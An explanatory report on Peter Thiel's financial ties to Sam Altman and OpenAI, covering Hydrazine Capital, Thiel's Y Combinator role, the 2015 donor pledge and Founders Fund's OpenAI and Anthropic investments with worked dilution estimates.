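# Founders Fund's stake in OpenAI and Peter Thiel's connection to Sam Altman

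## How did Peter Thiel come to back Sam Altman?

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The two have done business since 2012, when Thiel invested in Altman's first venture fund, Hydrazine Capital. Thiel was among the donors who pledged money to OpenAI at its launch in 2015, and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, began buying OpenAI shares in 2023. These three dealings involved different money and gave Thiel different rights.

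Thiel started Founders Fund in 2005 with Ken Howery and Luke Nosek, colleagues from PayPal. The same year, Altman dropped out of Stanford University to run Loopt, a service that let people share their location with friends. Loopt went through the first class of Y Combinator, a programme that gives new startups a little money and a few months of advice in return for shares. Altman was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI during that time.

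### Funds, gifts and shares

A venture firm's partners raise money for a fund, pick the startups and decide when to sell. The fund's limited partners supply most of the cash and have no say in where it goes. The firm's partners usually invest some of their own money too. If the fund does well, the limited partners get back what they put in plus most of the profit, and the firm's partners customarily keep about a fifth of the profit.

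Founders Fund's most recent fund raised $6 billion, of which $4.5 billion came from limited partners, including sovereign wealth funds, and $1.5 billion from the firm's senior management and employees, including Thiel. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) attributes these figures to unnamed people. About three-quarters of the money in a fund like this therefore comes from outsiders, and Thiel's share of the rest is not stated, though he belongs to the firm that chooses the investments.

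At Hydrazine the roles were reversed, with Altman choosing the investments and Thiel providing money. A limited partner in Hydrazine has a claim on whatever the fund owns, but not on its manager's other ventures or a company the manager later runs.

A share is part ownership of a company, so it rises in value with the company, the holder can sell it, and it often carries a vote. A nonprofit has no owners and therefore no shares, so someone who donates a million dollars to it has no right to a return, however valuable the organisation later becomes.

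The distinction matters here because OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which could take gifts but had no shares to sell. In 2019 it added a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could buy a stake but earn only up to a set limit. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Altman owns no equity in it, according to *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him* (Fore, 2026).

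### Hydrazine Capital

Altman sold Loopt in 2012 for little more than the company had raised from investors (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024, *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*). He still made about $5 million. In April of that year, he and his brother Jack started Hydrazine Capital, and he invested a large part of the Loopt money in it.

In February 2024, Forbes Australia put the first fund at $20 million, in a passage that the claim-checking site Lenz reproduces. Wikipedia's *Sam Altman* gives $21 million. The difference looks like rounding.

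The accounts agree that Thiel was the fund's largest outside investor, but none gives the amount he invested. Fore describes him that way, and Forbes Australia, citing two unnamed sources, called him its "anchor investor", meaning the backer whose early and large commitment gets a fund off the ground. The largest outside investor could still have supplied much less than half of the fund, but Wikipedia goes further and says that most of the $21 million came from Thiel. If that is right, he put in more than $10.5 million, and perhaps as much as $18 million, assuming that "a large part" of Altman's $5 million means at least half. Both figures are estimates based on imprecise wording.

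Altman put 75% of the fund's capital into companies that had come through Y Combinator, according to the 2016 profile of him in *The New Yorker*, as cited by Forbes Australia. That would be about $15 million or $16 million. He was an alumnus of the programme and knew its founders, which gave him an advantage over most investors when buying into these companies. It is less clear which companies the first fund held. Profiles of Altman list early bets on Airbnb, Stripe, Reddit and Instacart, but they seldom separate what he bought with his own money from what each of his funds bought.

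Thiel invested in Reddit, the discussion site, in his own right as well as backing Altman. In September 2014 Reddit (2014) announced that it had raised $50 million in a round led by Altman. It listed Thiel separately, among the other participants, with the venture capitalist Ron Conway and the rapper Snoop Dogg. The distinction matters because Reddit is probably the best-known investment associated with Hydrazine, and a reader could easily assume that Thiel's 2012 money paid for it.

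Ten years later, Reddit had to disclose its large shareholders to sell shares to the public. A footnote in a draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) breaks down the roughly 12.2 million shares that entities affiliated with Altman held at the end of 2023. Hydrazine Capital II, the second fund, held about 9.85 million of them (81%), and the first fund is not listed. Most of the rest belonged to vehicles of Apollo Projects, an investment fund that Altman set up with his brothers. These shares match Apollo's 2021 purchases of $50 million and $10 million. The Hydrazine shares must therefore have come from other purchases, probably in the 2014 round, although the filing does not date them.

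Reddit went public in March 2024 at $34 a share (Fortune, 2024), which made Hydrazine II's holding worth about $335 million. Newcomer, citing The Information, put the combined stake of all the Altman-run entities at $415 million when trading began. By the end of October the share price had reached $114, making the fund's holding worth about $1.1 billion and the whole Altman-linked stake about $1.4 billion. A fund's limited partners have a claim on its gains, so *Sam Altman's decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* (Confino, 2024) oversimplifies by treating the entire $1.4 billion as Altman's own.

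Thiel may have been one of the second fund's limited partners. Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information described Hydrazine as a firm that invests capital from Altman and from others "like Peter Thiel", but she did not distinguish one fund from another, so her description is also consistent with his having backed only the first. The known outside investor in the second fund is the University of Michigan's endowment, which put in $105 million, five times the size of the whole first fund. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, used a freedom of information request to get a list of the endowment's venture investments, which showed that two of its largest-ever venture cheques went to Hydrazine. Thiel's documented route to a profit on Reddit is the stake he bought directly in 2014. Its size is unknown, but he is not on the company's list of holders with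 more than 5%.

Altman launched the fourth fund in March 2023. Michigan put in $75 million, and Dan Feder, a senior investment manager at the endowment, told Mathews that the university was the fund's "only outside investor". Thiel therefore has no money in it, unless Feder was counting him as an insider, which would be an odd use of the word. Michigan's list includes no investment in the third fund, so that fund's backers remain unidentified.

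Hydrazine is still active. *Sam Altman is secretly backing a startup building software* (Tolomia, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider story, reports that Hydrazine backed Alfred, a startup that makes software for robotics and car engineers, in 2026. Hydrazine has also made Altman rich. Bloomberg estimated in March 2024 that he was worth at least $2 billion, with $1.2 billion of it in the Hydrazine funds. Thiel's money helped start the firm in 2012, when Altman was 27 and had one disappointing company behind him, and it probably meant more to him then than a comparable sum would have later.

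### The startup referrals

Besides a stake in a fund, Thiel got a yearly tip from Altman about a promising Y Combinator startup, according to Keach Hagey, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025). She names Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes; Stripe, which processes online payments; and Zenefits, which sold software for managing staff and their health insurance.

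Altman's tips were valuable to an investor like Thiel. Y Combinator funds companies in large batches, most of them fail, and nearly all of a venture fund's profit comes from the few that become enormous. Altman knew the founders, and from 2014 he ran the whole programme, so his tips narrowed the search.

Two of the three tips were excellent. Airbnb and Stripe both became very large companies, and early investors in either made many times their money. At the third, Zenefits, the chief executive resigned in 2016 amid an insurance-licensing scandal, and the company cut its own valuation by more than half. A venture fund can easily absorb such a loss, because it can lose no more than it invested in a company, while its potential gains have no such limit. Founders Fund does not publish its results deal by deal, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it earned from Altman's advice, or know how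 far it relied on him for companies that every large investor in Silicon Valley was watching anyway.

Thiel financed Altman and, by Altman's own account, taught him, and the referrals show that Altman was also one of Thiel's sources. Thiel's regard for Altman seems to have gone beyond business. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of Hagey's book, quotes Thiel as telling her, "We should treat him as more of a messiah figure." It is hard to tell from the quote alone how ironic he was being.

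### Thiel at Y Combinator

Altman made the relationship official on 10 March 2015, when he announced on Y Combinator's website that Thiel was joining as one of ten part-time partners (Altman, 2015, *Welcome Peter*). Part-time partners advised startups as the regular partners did, but for fewer hours, as Y Combinator's *Welcome Kevin, Michael, Steve, Dalton, and Andrew* (2013) had explained when an earlier group joined. The 2015 announcement did not give Thiel a role in running the organisation.

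Altman acknowledged that Thiel's role at Y Combinator created a conflict of interest. Y Combinator generally avoided people who worked for other investment firms, since they could use inside information to invest in the best startups first. Altman wrote that Thiel was "so good we felt like we had to make an exception". As a condition, neither Thiel nor his investment entities, which would include Founders Fund, could invest in a company while it was in the programme or for three months after Demo Day, when each batch presents to investors.

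That rule stopped Thiel from investing in Y Combinator companies ahead of other investors. He could keep buying into companies that had left the programme long before, such as Airbnb, which went through it in 2009, and Altman could keep recommending them.

In the same post, Altman named Thiel and Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham as the two people who had taught him the most about investing in startups. He credited both men again on a podcast in the summer of 2026, this time with the lesson that the best opportunities are "almost never the ones that look really popular", as quoted by Fore.

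Thiel had been in the role for nine months when Altman and others launched OpenAI, with Thiel among the donors. The following year, Thiel endorsed Donald Trump for president and gave money to his campaign, and critics in the technology industry asked why Y Combinator kept him on. Altman openly opposed Trump but defended Thiel in a series of tweets and a blog post in October 2016. "YC is not going to fire someone for supporting a major party nominee," he wrote in a tweet quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Y Combinator Cuts Ties With Peter Thiel After Ending Part-Time Partner Program*. He argued that cutting off opposing views leads to extremism, and that a democracy needs diversity of opinion even when it is painful.

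The argument should be judged on its merits, and many people who had never taken Thiel's money agreed with it. But Altman was hardly neutral, because he had built his first fund with Thiel's backing.

Y Combinator became less forthcoming after the election. In February 2017 it was starting to work with the American Civil Liberties Union, a frequent opponent of the new administration, and a TechCrunch reporter asked about Thiel's role. Kat Manalac, a Y Combinator partner, replied, "He is not a partner. He never has been." This seems to contradict the 2015 post, unless she meant only the 19 full-time partners. She later added that Thiel would have nothing to do with the ACLU work. BuzzFeed News inferred from this that he still had some connection with Y Combinator.

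Thiel's affiliation with Y Combinator ended without an announcement. In November 2017 the social network Gab, whose founder Y Combinator had expelled, noticed that someone had added the line "Peter Thiel is no longer affiliated with Y Combinator" to the top of Altman's old post. It is unclear when he left. A source close to Y Combinator told BuzzFeed News that the part-time programme had closed in 2016, yet the organisation was still adding people to it in November of that year. The post's source code recorded edits on 30 October 2017, which may have included the new line. Thiel therefore left at some point in the twelve months after the election.

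The reason for the parting is no more certain than the date. *Y Combinator Has Quietly Cut Ties With Peter Thiel* (Morris, 2017) placed it in the context of a year in which Thiel's politics had put him at odds with much of the industry. The source gave a more routine explanation, saying that the programme ended, some of the part-time partners moved to a new group of "experts", and Thiel did not join them. Both could be true, since his not joining would have been a convenient way for either side to let the arrangement lapse. Altman and a spokesman for Thiel declined to comment.

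## What did Thiel promise OpenAI in 2015, and what did he give?

OpenAI named nine backers in a press release at its launch on 11 December 2015. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduces the release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Six of the backers were people: Altman; Thiel; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and was OpenAI's co-chair with Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator. The other three were Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power; Infosys, an Indian technology company; and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. Four of the nine (Altman, Livingston, Thiel and YC Research) had a formal tie to Y Combinator.

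OpenAI wrote that "these funders have committed $1 billion" in total and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. It did not say how much each donor had committed or when anyone had to pay.

Thiel's own commitment could therefore have been almost any part of the $1 billion, which was the combined figure for nine funders, so it is wrong to write that he pledged the whole amount. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* named him in the headline and accurately reported a billion dollars of private funding "from people like Thiel and Amazon Web Services", but a hurried reader could mistake that total for Thiel's own pledge. An equal split would have been about $111 million each, but there is good reason to doubt that the funders split it equally.

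Musk said that OpenAI should announce $1 billion, according to OpenAI (2024). In an email before the launch, he argued that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." With that guarantee, the other eight funders could have promised very little between them. Musk conceded in court in 2026 that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars (The Verge, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026).

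In a later court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) attributed the whole sum to him, writing that he "pledged $1 billion in donations" without mentioning the other funders. The two sides were suing each other by then, and OpenAI had an interest in showing how far Musk had fallen short. The 2015 announcement is the better guide to what the group publicly promised.

### The money that arrived

The OpenAI nonprofit received far less than $1 billion. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's tax returns, lists revenue of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017, nearly all from donations. Donations peaked in 2018 and had almost stopped by 2020, when OpenAI was raising money through its capped-profit company.

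| Year | Donations to the OpenAI nonprofit |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million |
| Total | $133.2 million |

The total is about 13% of the $1 billion announced in 2015. OpenAI spent about $40 million in 2016 and 2017 combined, or 4% of the announced sum, which fits the "tiny fraction" it had forecast. The low total therefore does not mean the donors broke their word, at least at first.

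The shortfall began to matter when Musk suspended his quarterly donations in the summer of 2017. "We were kind of running the org on a shoestring," Altman testified, quoted in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half of that. It would not have been in this position if it had access to $1 billion, so the 2015 commitment looks more like a statement of intent than money OpenAI could spend.

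Musk gave about $38 million of the $133 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's summary of the undisputed facts in his lawsuit against OpenAI (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw, 2026). He paid most of it in quarterly gifts of $5 million, and $12.7 million of it went toward OpenAI's office rent. Musk had posted in 2023 that he gave about $100 million, but under oath he too cited the lower figure, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

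OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. The tax returns agree well with this, since subtracting Musk's $38 million from the total leaves about $95 million from other donors. That $95 million includes whatever Thiel gave the nonprofit in those years.

### Why the tax returns don't settle it

A charity like OpenAI reports its large donors to the tax authority, but the public copies of its returns omit their names. Other charities' returns sometimes supply the missing names, because they list the grants those charities made. They help less in OpenAI's case because much of its early money passed through intermediaries.

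At first OpenAI did not have its own tax exemption. YC Org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, acted as its fiscal sponsor, accepting tax-deductible gifts on OpenAI's behalf and passing them on. YC Org granted OpenAI $16.0 million in 2017, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*. That was nearly half of what OpenAI received that year. Musk supplied much of it, since OpenAI acknowledged two gifts of $5 million from him through YC Org in the first half of 2017. Any of the other funders could have supplied the rest.

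Some donors also used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity such as Fidelity Charitable or Vanguard Charitable. The donor puts money in and recommends where it should go, but the sponsor legally owns it and makes the grant. Musk used both sponsors. One of the major 2018 donors discussed in Altman's testimony was identified only as "Fidelity Charitable", which doesn't show whose money it was. Thiel could have given this way, but there is no evidence that he did.

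We can't work out Thiel's share by subtracting the known donors' gifts from OpenAI's revenue each year, either. Musk's money manager put Musk's 2016 gifts at $15.4 million, more than OpenAI's entire revenue that year, presumably because YC Org still held some of the money when the year ended.

### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and the exhibits include much of the founders' early correspondence about money. These exhibits are the best evidence so far of what OpenAI expected from its smaller donors.

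The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the key exhibit, No. 71, an email chain that starts in February 2016, two months after the launch. Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more than he had budgeted, because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. They settled on $20 million a year from Musk for three years, $10 million a year from Altman, and $5 million a year from other donors.

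Over three years, that comes to $60 million from Musk, $30 million from Altman and $15 million from everyone else. The announcement named seven other funders, so an even split of the $15 million would have been about $2.1 million each. Thiel may have pledged more than that, or nothing. Even if he had pledged the entire $15 million, it would have been 1.5% of the $1 billion that appeared beside his name in headlines.

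But this was a budget, and actual donations differed from almost all of it. Musk gave well under $60 million. Altman seems to have missed his target too, although reports of his testimony conflict. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he gave $3.75 million at the start and later "a multiple of that" to employees in equity he held, while KTVU's *Live updates* reports that he testified to giving more than $20 million in cash. The other donors gave several times what the plan assumed.

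Much of that extra money came from people who were not on the 2015 list. In February 2018 OpenAI announced new donors, including the video game executive Gabe Newell and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and said Hoffman was significantly increasing his contribution. The Verge lists the major donors for 2018 as Hoffman's foundation, Fidelity Charitable, Newell, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Amazon Web Services and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Thiel is not on that list, though he may have made a smaller gift that year or given in an earlier year.

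The most likely source of a figure for Thiel's donations is exhibit No. 1293, a list of undisputed facts that covers gifts from people other than Musk between 2016 and 2020. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* (2026) reports that the second-largest donation on the list is Newell's, at $20,008,279. Any single gift from Thiel on the list must therefore be smaller, unless his was the largest, which would be surprising because accounts of OpenAI's biggest donors don't mention him. The article gives no figure for Thiel, but it was written for people who play Newell's games, so little can be inferred from the omission.

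The reports of Musk's and Altman's testimony contain no figure for Thiel either. The lawyers were arguing about Musk's money and produced a full list of his payments from May 2016 to September 2020, but they had no similar reason to go through Thiel's.

Thiel publicly joined a group pledge of $1 billion. His share of the pledge and the amount he paid, if any, remain unknown. A gift in the low millions would best fit the 2016 plan, but that is a guess based on a budget.

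### What a donor got

Donors to OpenAI got no shares, and a donation did not automatically come with a board seat. The tax returns collected by ProPublica list OpenAI's directors for every year from 2016 to 2024. Musk and Hoffman are among them, but Thiel is not.

Altman does not seem to have had Thiel in mind for such a role. In June 2015 he emailed Musk a plan under which he, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz would govern the future lab. The only mention of Thiel in The Verge's catalogue of the exhibits is in the same email, where Altman asked Musk to drop in about once a month and offered Thiel's part-time partnership at Y Combinator as a model.

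Donors may have had one legal right, to ask a court to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk, as a mere donor, could not bring such a claim. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and let the case go to trial. But in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

OpenAI's plans to form a company made the question of what it owed its donors more pressing. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that someone could build a closed, for-profit business on it.

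OpenAI launched a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. Donations had paid for much of that work, but a donor who wanted a stake in the company had to invest separately. Some donors, especially Musk, later complained of roughly this.

The terms were unusual for an investment. Altman sent Musk a term sheet in August 2018, with a warning at the top that investors could lose everything and would be wise to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed legal duties only to the nonprofit. When OpenAI set up the company, it offered equity to at least one early donor, Musk, as Altman reminded him in a 2022 text message. Musk turned it down.

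There is no evidence that Thiel got a stake. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that most of the money in the first round would probably come from Hoffman, with some perhaps from companies. Microsoft followed in July 2019 with $1 billion, in return for a share of the profits, capped at $20 billion. Thiel does not come up in the accounts of either round. He could still have made a small investment, since neither Musk's lawyers nor OpenAI's were trying to list the shareholders. The earliest known stake on Thiel's side is the one Founders Fund bought in 2023.

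## What did Founders Fund buy in 2023, and what has it done since?

Founders Fund bought into OpenAI through a tender offer that OpenAI organised in early 2023. In a tender offer, a company arranges a price and a group of outside buyers so that existing holders can sell some of their stakes. Startups often pay their staff partly in equity, which is hard to sell otherwise because no stock exchange lists it.

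OpenAI began arranging the sale in the autumn of 2022 and negotiated with investors for months, according to Victor and Woo in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. The employees sold "profit units", which were rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits. The sale came to a little over $300 million, or roughly $750,000 for each of OpenAI's about 400 employees, although only some of them sold and other existing holders may have sold too. The money went to the sellers, but OpenAI benefited indirectly because the chance to cash out helped it keep staff whom its competitors wanted to hire.

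At the same time, Microsoft was negotiating a much larger deal to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI itself, money that OpenAI meant to spend on computing, research and staff (Mathews and Kahn, 2023, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*). The two deals were separate but easy to confuse. Reuters first reported the share sale as worth $10 billion or more, then corrected the figure to $300 million.

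Founders Fund's 2023 purchase therefore did not fund any of OpenAI's research. It was also separate from anything Thiel donated to the nonprofit after the 2015 pledge.

### The evidence for the purchase

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report, on 5 January 2023, that Founders Fund and another venture firm, Thrive Capital, were in talks to buy at least $300 million of OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. It cited unnamed people, and Bloomberg summarised its report in *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI in Talks for $29 Billion Value, WSJ Says* (2023). Fortune independently confirmed the valuation a few days later. The Journal's report covers only talks, so it doesn't show by itself that Founders Fund bought any shares.

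In April, TechCrunch reported that the sale had closed. It had seen documents naming five buyers: Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive, K2 Global and Tiger Global. Its report that Founders Fund was also a buyer relied only on a source. Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global had reportedly bought OpenAI shares from existing holders before, at a valuation of about $20 billion.

The best evidence of the purchase came about a year later. *Some OpenAI Investors Sit Out Share Sale*, by Natasha Mascarenhas and Kate Clark of The Information, reported as fact that Founders Fund agreed in January 2023 to buy from existing holders at a price implying a $29 billion valuation. That describes only an agreement, but TechCrunch's source indicated that the purchase was completed, and later reports treat the firm as an OpenAI investor, so it is safe to say that Founders Fund bought in 2023.

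The price is slightly less certain. Victor and Woo put the valuation at roughly $27 billion, while Babu's *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* cites TechCrunch's range of $27 billion to $29 billion. The amount Founders Fund spent is unpublished. An equal split of $300 million among the six reported buyers would have been $50 million each, but buyers in such a sale seldom take equal amounts.

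### A pause, then a bigger purchase

OpenAI organised another tender offer in late 2023, at a valuation of $86 billion (Fortune, 2023). That was three times the price Founders Fund had paid less than a year earlier, and the firm didn't buy any more. Mascarenhas and Clark counted it among the cautious investors and reported that it had largely avoided generative AI companies. Some venture firms thought prices were too high and Google and Amazon would be hard to compete with. Both employees and existing investors could sell in this tender offer, but there is no report that Founders Fund did.

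By March 2025, Founders Fund had become less cautious about OpenAI. It was in talks to join a $40 billion round that OpenAI was arranging, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, according to unnamed people cited by The Japan Times (2025). When OpenAI announced the round at the end of that month, a source told Reuters that the other investors were Microsoft, Coatue Management, Altimeter Capital and Thrive. The source did not name Founders Fund, but SoftBank was still looking for partners to take on $10 billion of its own commitment (Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*).

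Founders Fund eventually joined the round. OpenAI collected $8.3 billion of it in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) listed Founders Fund among the participants. OpenAI was selling new shares this time, so the money went to the company. This was Founders Fund's first known direct investment in OpenAI.

Founders Fund probably invested much more in OpenAI in 2025 than it had in 2023. It had just closed a $4.6 billion fund for mature startups, which its law firm, Cooley, announced in *Founders Fund Closes $4.6 Billion Growth III Fund* (2025). A person familiar with the firm's fundraising told Julia Hornstein of The Information that it spent that fund on seven companies, including OpenAI, at an average of $600 million each.

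Published figures are available for two of the seven investments: $1.25 billion in the AI company Anthropic and $1 billion in the weapons maker Anduril (Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report). At an average of $600 million, the seven investments total $4.2 billion, which leaves about $1.95 billion for the other five, or an average of about $390 million each.

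The August 2025 figures point to a similar amount. The investment firm Dragoneer supplied $2.8 billion of the $8.3 billion. Fortune named eleven other participants, who invested at most $500 million each on average. Founders Fund could have invested much more or less than either average, but a few hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess. In 2023 all the buyers together spent only a little more than $300 million.

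### The 2026 rounds

Founders Fund probably did not invest in the $122 billion round that OpenAI closed on 31 March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) named 28 investors in its announcement, and Founders Fund was not one of them. The list was incomplete, since the announcement also mentioned $3 billion from unnamed individuals, and a small investment by Founders Fund could have gone unmentioned. But ten of the twelve firms that Fortune had named in the August 2025 financing are on the list, and the only other one missing is Tiger Global.

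OpenAI sought up to $30 billion more that autumn, in a round led by Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates, as a bridge to a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It is not known whether Founders Fund took part.

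Thrive, another venture firm, is selling part of its OpenAI stake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*). Lightspeed Venture Partners is raising $600 million for a new fund that will buy its older funds' holdings in OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies (Dina, 2026, *Lightspeed's continuation fund*). This lets the older funds' investors take their profits while Lightspeed keeps managing the shares. There is no report of Founders Fund doing either.

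As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish its cap table, the list of who owns how much of it. A supposedly leaked cap table circulated widely in April 2026, but it was labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and carried a warning that it was not an official disclosure, according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026). Someone outside the company had pieced it together, so it can't establish who owns what.

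OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, so the regulator can review the draft before the public sees it (Fortune, 2026). The public version might not mention Founders Fund. Like Reddit's, it would have to list holders of more than 5% of the company, but at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake that size would be worth $62.5 billion, far more than the firm's known dealings could have produced.

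### The investment in Anthropic

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude and one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. It named Founders Fund as one of five co-leads, behind the two lead investors (Anthropic, 2026). Founders Fund's role in that round is therefore better documented than anything it has done at OpenAI.

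The announcement does not say how much each firm invested. The reported $1.25 billion at a $350 billion valuation is consistent with the announcement, because $350 billion plus the $30 billion raised is $380 billion. An investment of that size would give Founders Fund about 0.33% of Anthropic. It also suggests that the firm put more money into Anthropic than into OpenAI, unless its OpenAI investment was far above the average for its fund.

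Reuters reported in October 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had asked investors in that month's $6.6 billion funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic. Founders Fund is not known to have joined that round, so OpenAI may never have asked it.

By 2026 many investors were backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 28 investors that OpenAI named in March, 17 were also in Anthropic's announcement seven weeks earlier, including three of the four firms that co-led Anthropic's round with Founders Fund. Founders Fund was not on OpenAI's list, but given this overlap, OpenAI is unlikely to have excluded it as punishment for investing in Anthropic. Founders Fund may have run out of money for large deals, since it had spent its $4.6 billion fund and did not finish raising the next one until about a month after OpenAI's round closed.

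### Profit caps and the 2025 conversion

The profit units that investors bought in 2023 were subject to OpenAI's cap on returns, set as a multiple of the original investment. The cap for the capped-profit company's first investors was about 100 times, according to Mathews and Kahn. Someone who invested $1 million could receive up to about $100 million, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's cap on its 2019 investment was 20 times.

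The cap on Founders Fund's units is unpublished, and knowing the multiple alone would not be enough to work out the fund's maximum profit, because it bought the units second-hand. Suppose OpenAI issued a unit for $1 with a cap of $100, and an investor later bought it for $20. The new owner could make at most five times their money if the cap stayed with the unit, but far more if OpenAI reset the cap at each sale.

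Under terms reported in January 2023, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, the other investors together another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%. Founders Fund's units would have been part of the other investors' 49%.

OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025 removed the upper limit on what Founders Fund could earn. All stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

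The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps. In return it got stock worth about $130 billion, and it will get more if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*). It also kept control of the company.

OpenAI had a strong financial reason to make the change. SoftBank had promised to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in December 2025 if it restructured by the end of the year. Otherwise, SoftBank would have cut its total investment in the round to $20 billion. Founders Fund invested in August 2025, when the caps were still in place but OpenAI was already working to remove them.

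### What a 2023 purchase could be worth

Nobody outside the deal knows how much Founders Fund bought. The entire sale was $300 million, or about 1% of OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion, and Founders Fund almost certainly got much less than that because there were at least five other buyers. As an illustration, an equal split among six buyers would have given each $50 million of shares, or 0.17% of the company.

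OpenAI's valuation rose 29-fold between that sale and the March 2026 round, from $29 billion to $852 billion. An early investor's holding grew less than that because each sale of new shares diluted the existing holders' percentage of the company. If a company raises $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money, the new investors own 13.3% of it. Every existing stake shrinks by the same proportion, so a holder with 1% is left with about 0.87%.

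The table applies this to a $50 million purchase. The figures for the 2024 round come from The Standard's *OpenAI close to finalizing US$40 billion funding haul*.

| Event | Share of OpenAI | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 tender offer at $29 billion | 0.172% | $50 million |
| October 2024: $6.6 billion raised at $157 billion | 0.165% | $259 million |
| 2025: $40 billion raised at $300 billion | 0.143% | $429 million |
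| March 2026: $122 billion raised at $852 billion | 0.123% | $1.05 billion |
| November 2026: $11 billion raised at $1.25 trillion | 0.122% | $1.52 billion |

By March 2026 the holding would have been worth about 21 times its cost, and by November about 30 times. Using the lower 2023 valuation of $27 billion raises the March figure to 22 times. A return of 21 times would have just exceeded a cap like Microsoft's, so the 2025 conversion may already have benefited the 2023 buyers.

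OpenAI had not received all the money in these rounds when it announced them. Amazon, for example, will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026)). If Amazon never pays that $35 billion and gets no shares for it, Founders Fund's holding would be 0.128% of OpenAI after the March round instead of 0.123%. The holding's value would be the same because the share price would not change.

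The real return could also be lower because OpenAI keeps issuing shares to its employees, which dilutes other shareholders. The Foundation's rights to more stock, valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, would dilute them further if it gets the shares (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). The calculation also treats a 2023 profit unit as an ordinary share, but OpenAI had to convert the units into stock, and the rate Founders Fund received is not public. The fund could have ended up with more or less than 0.143% after the 2025 round.

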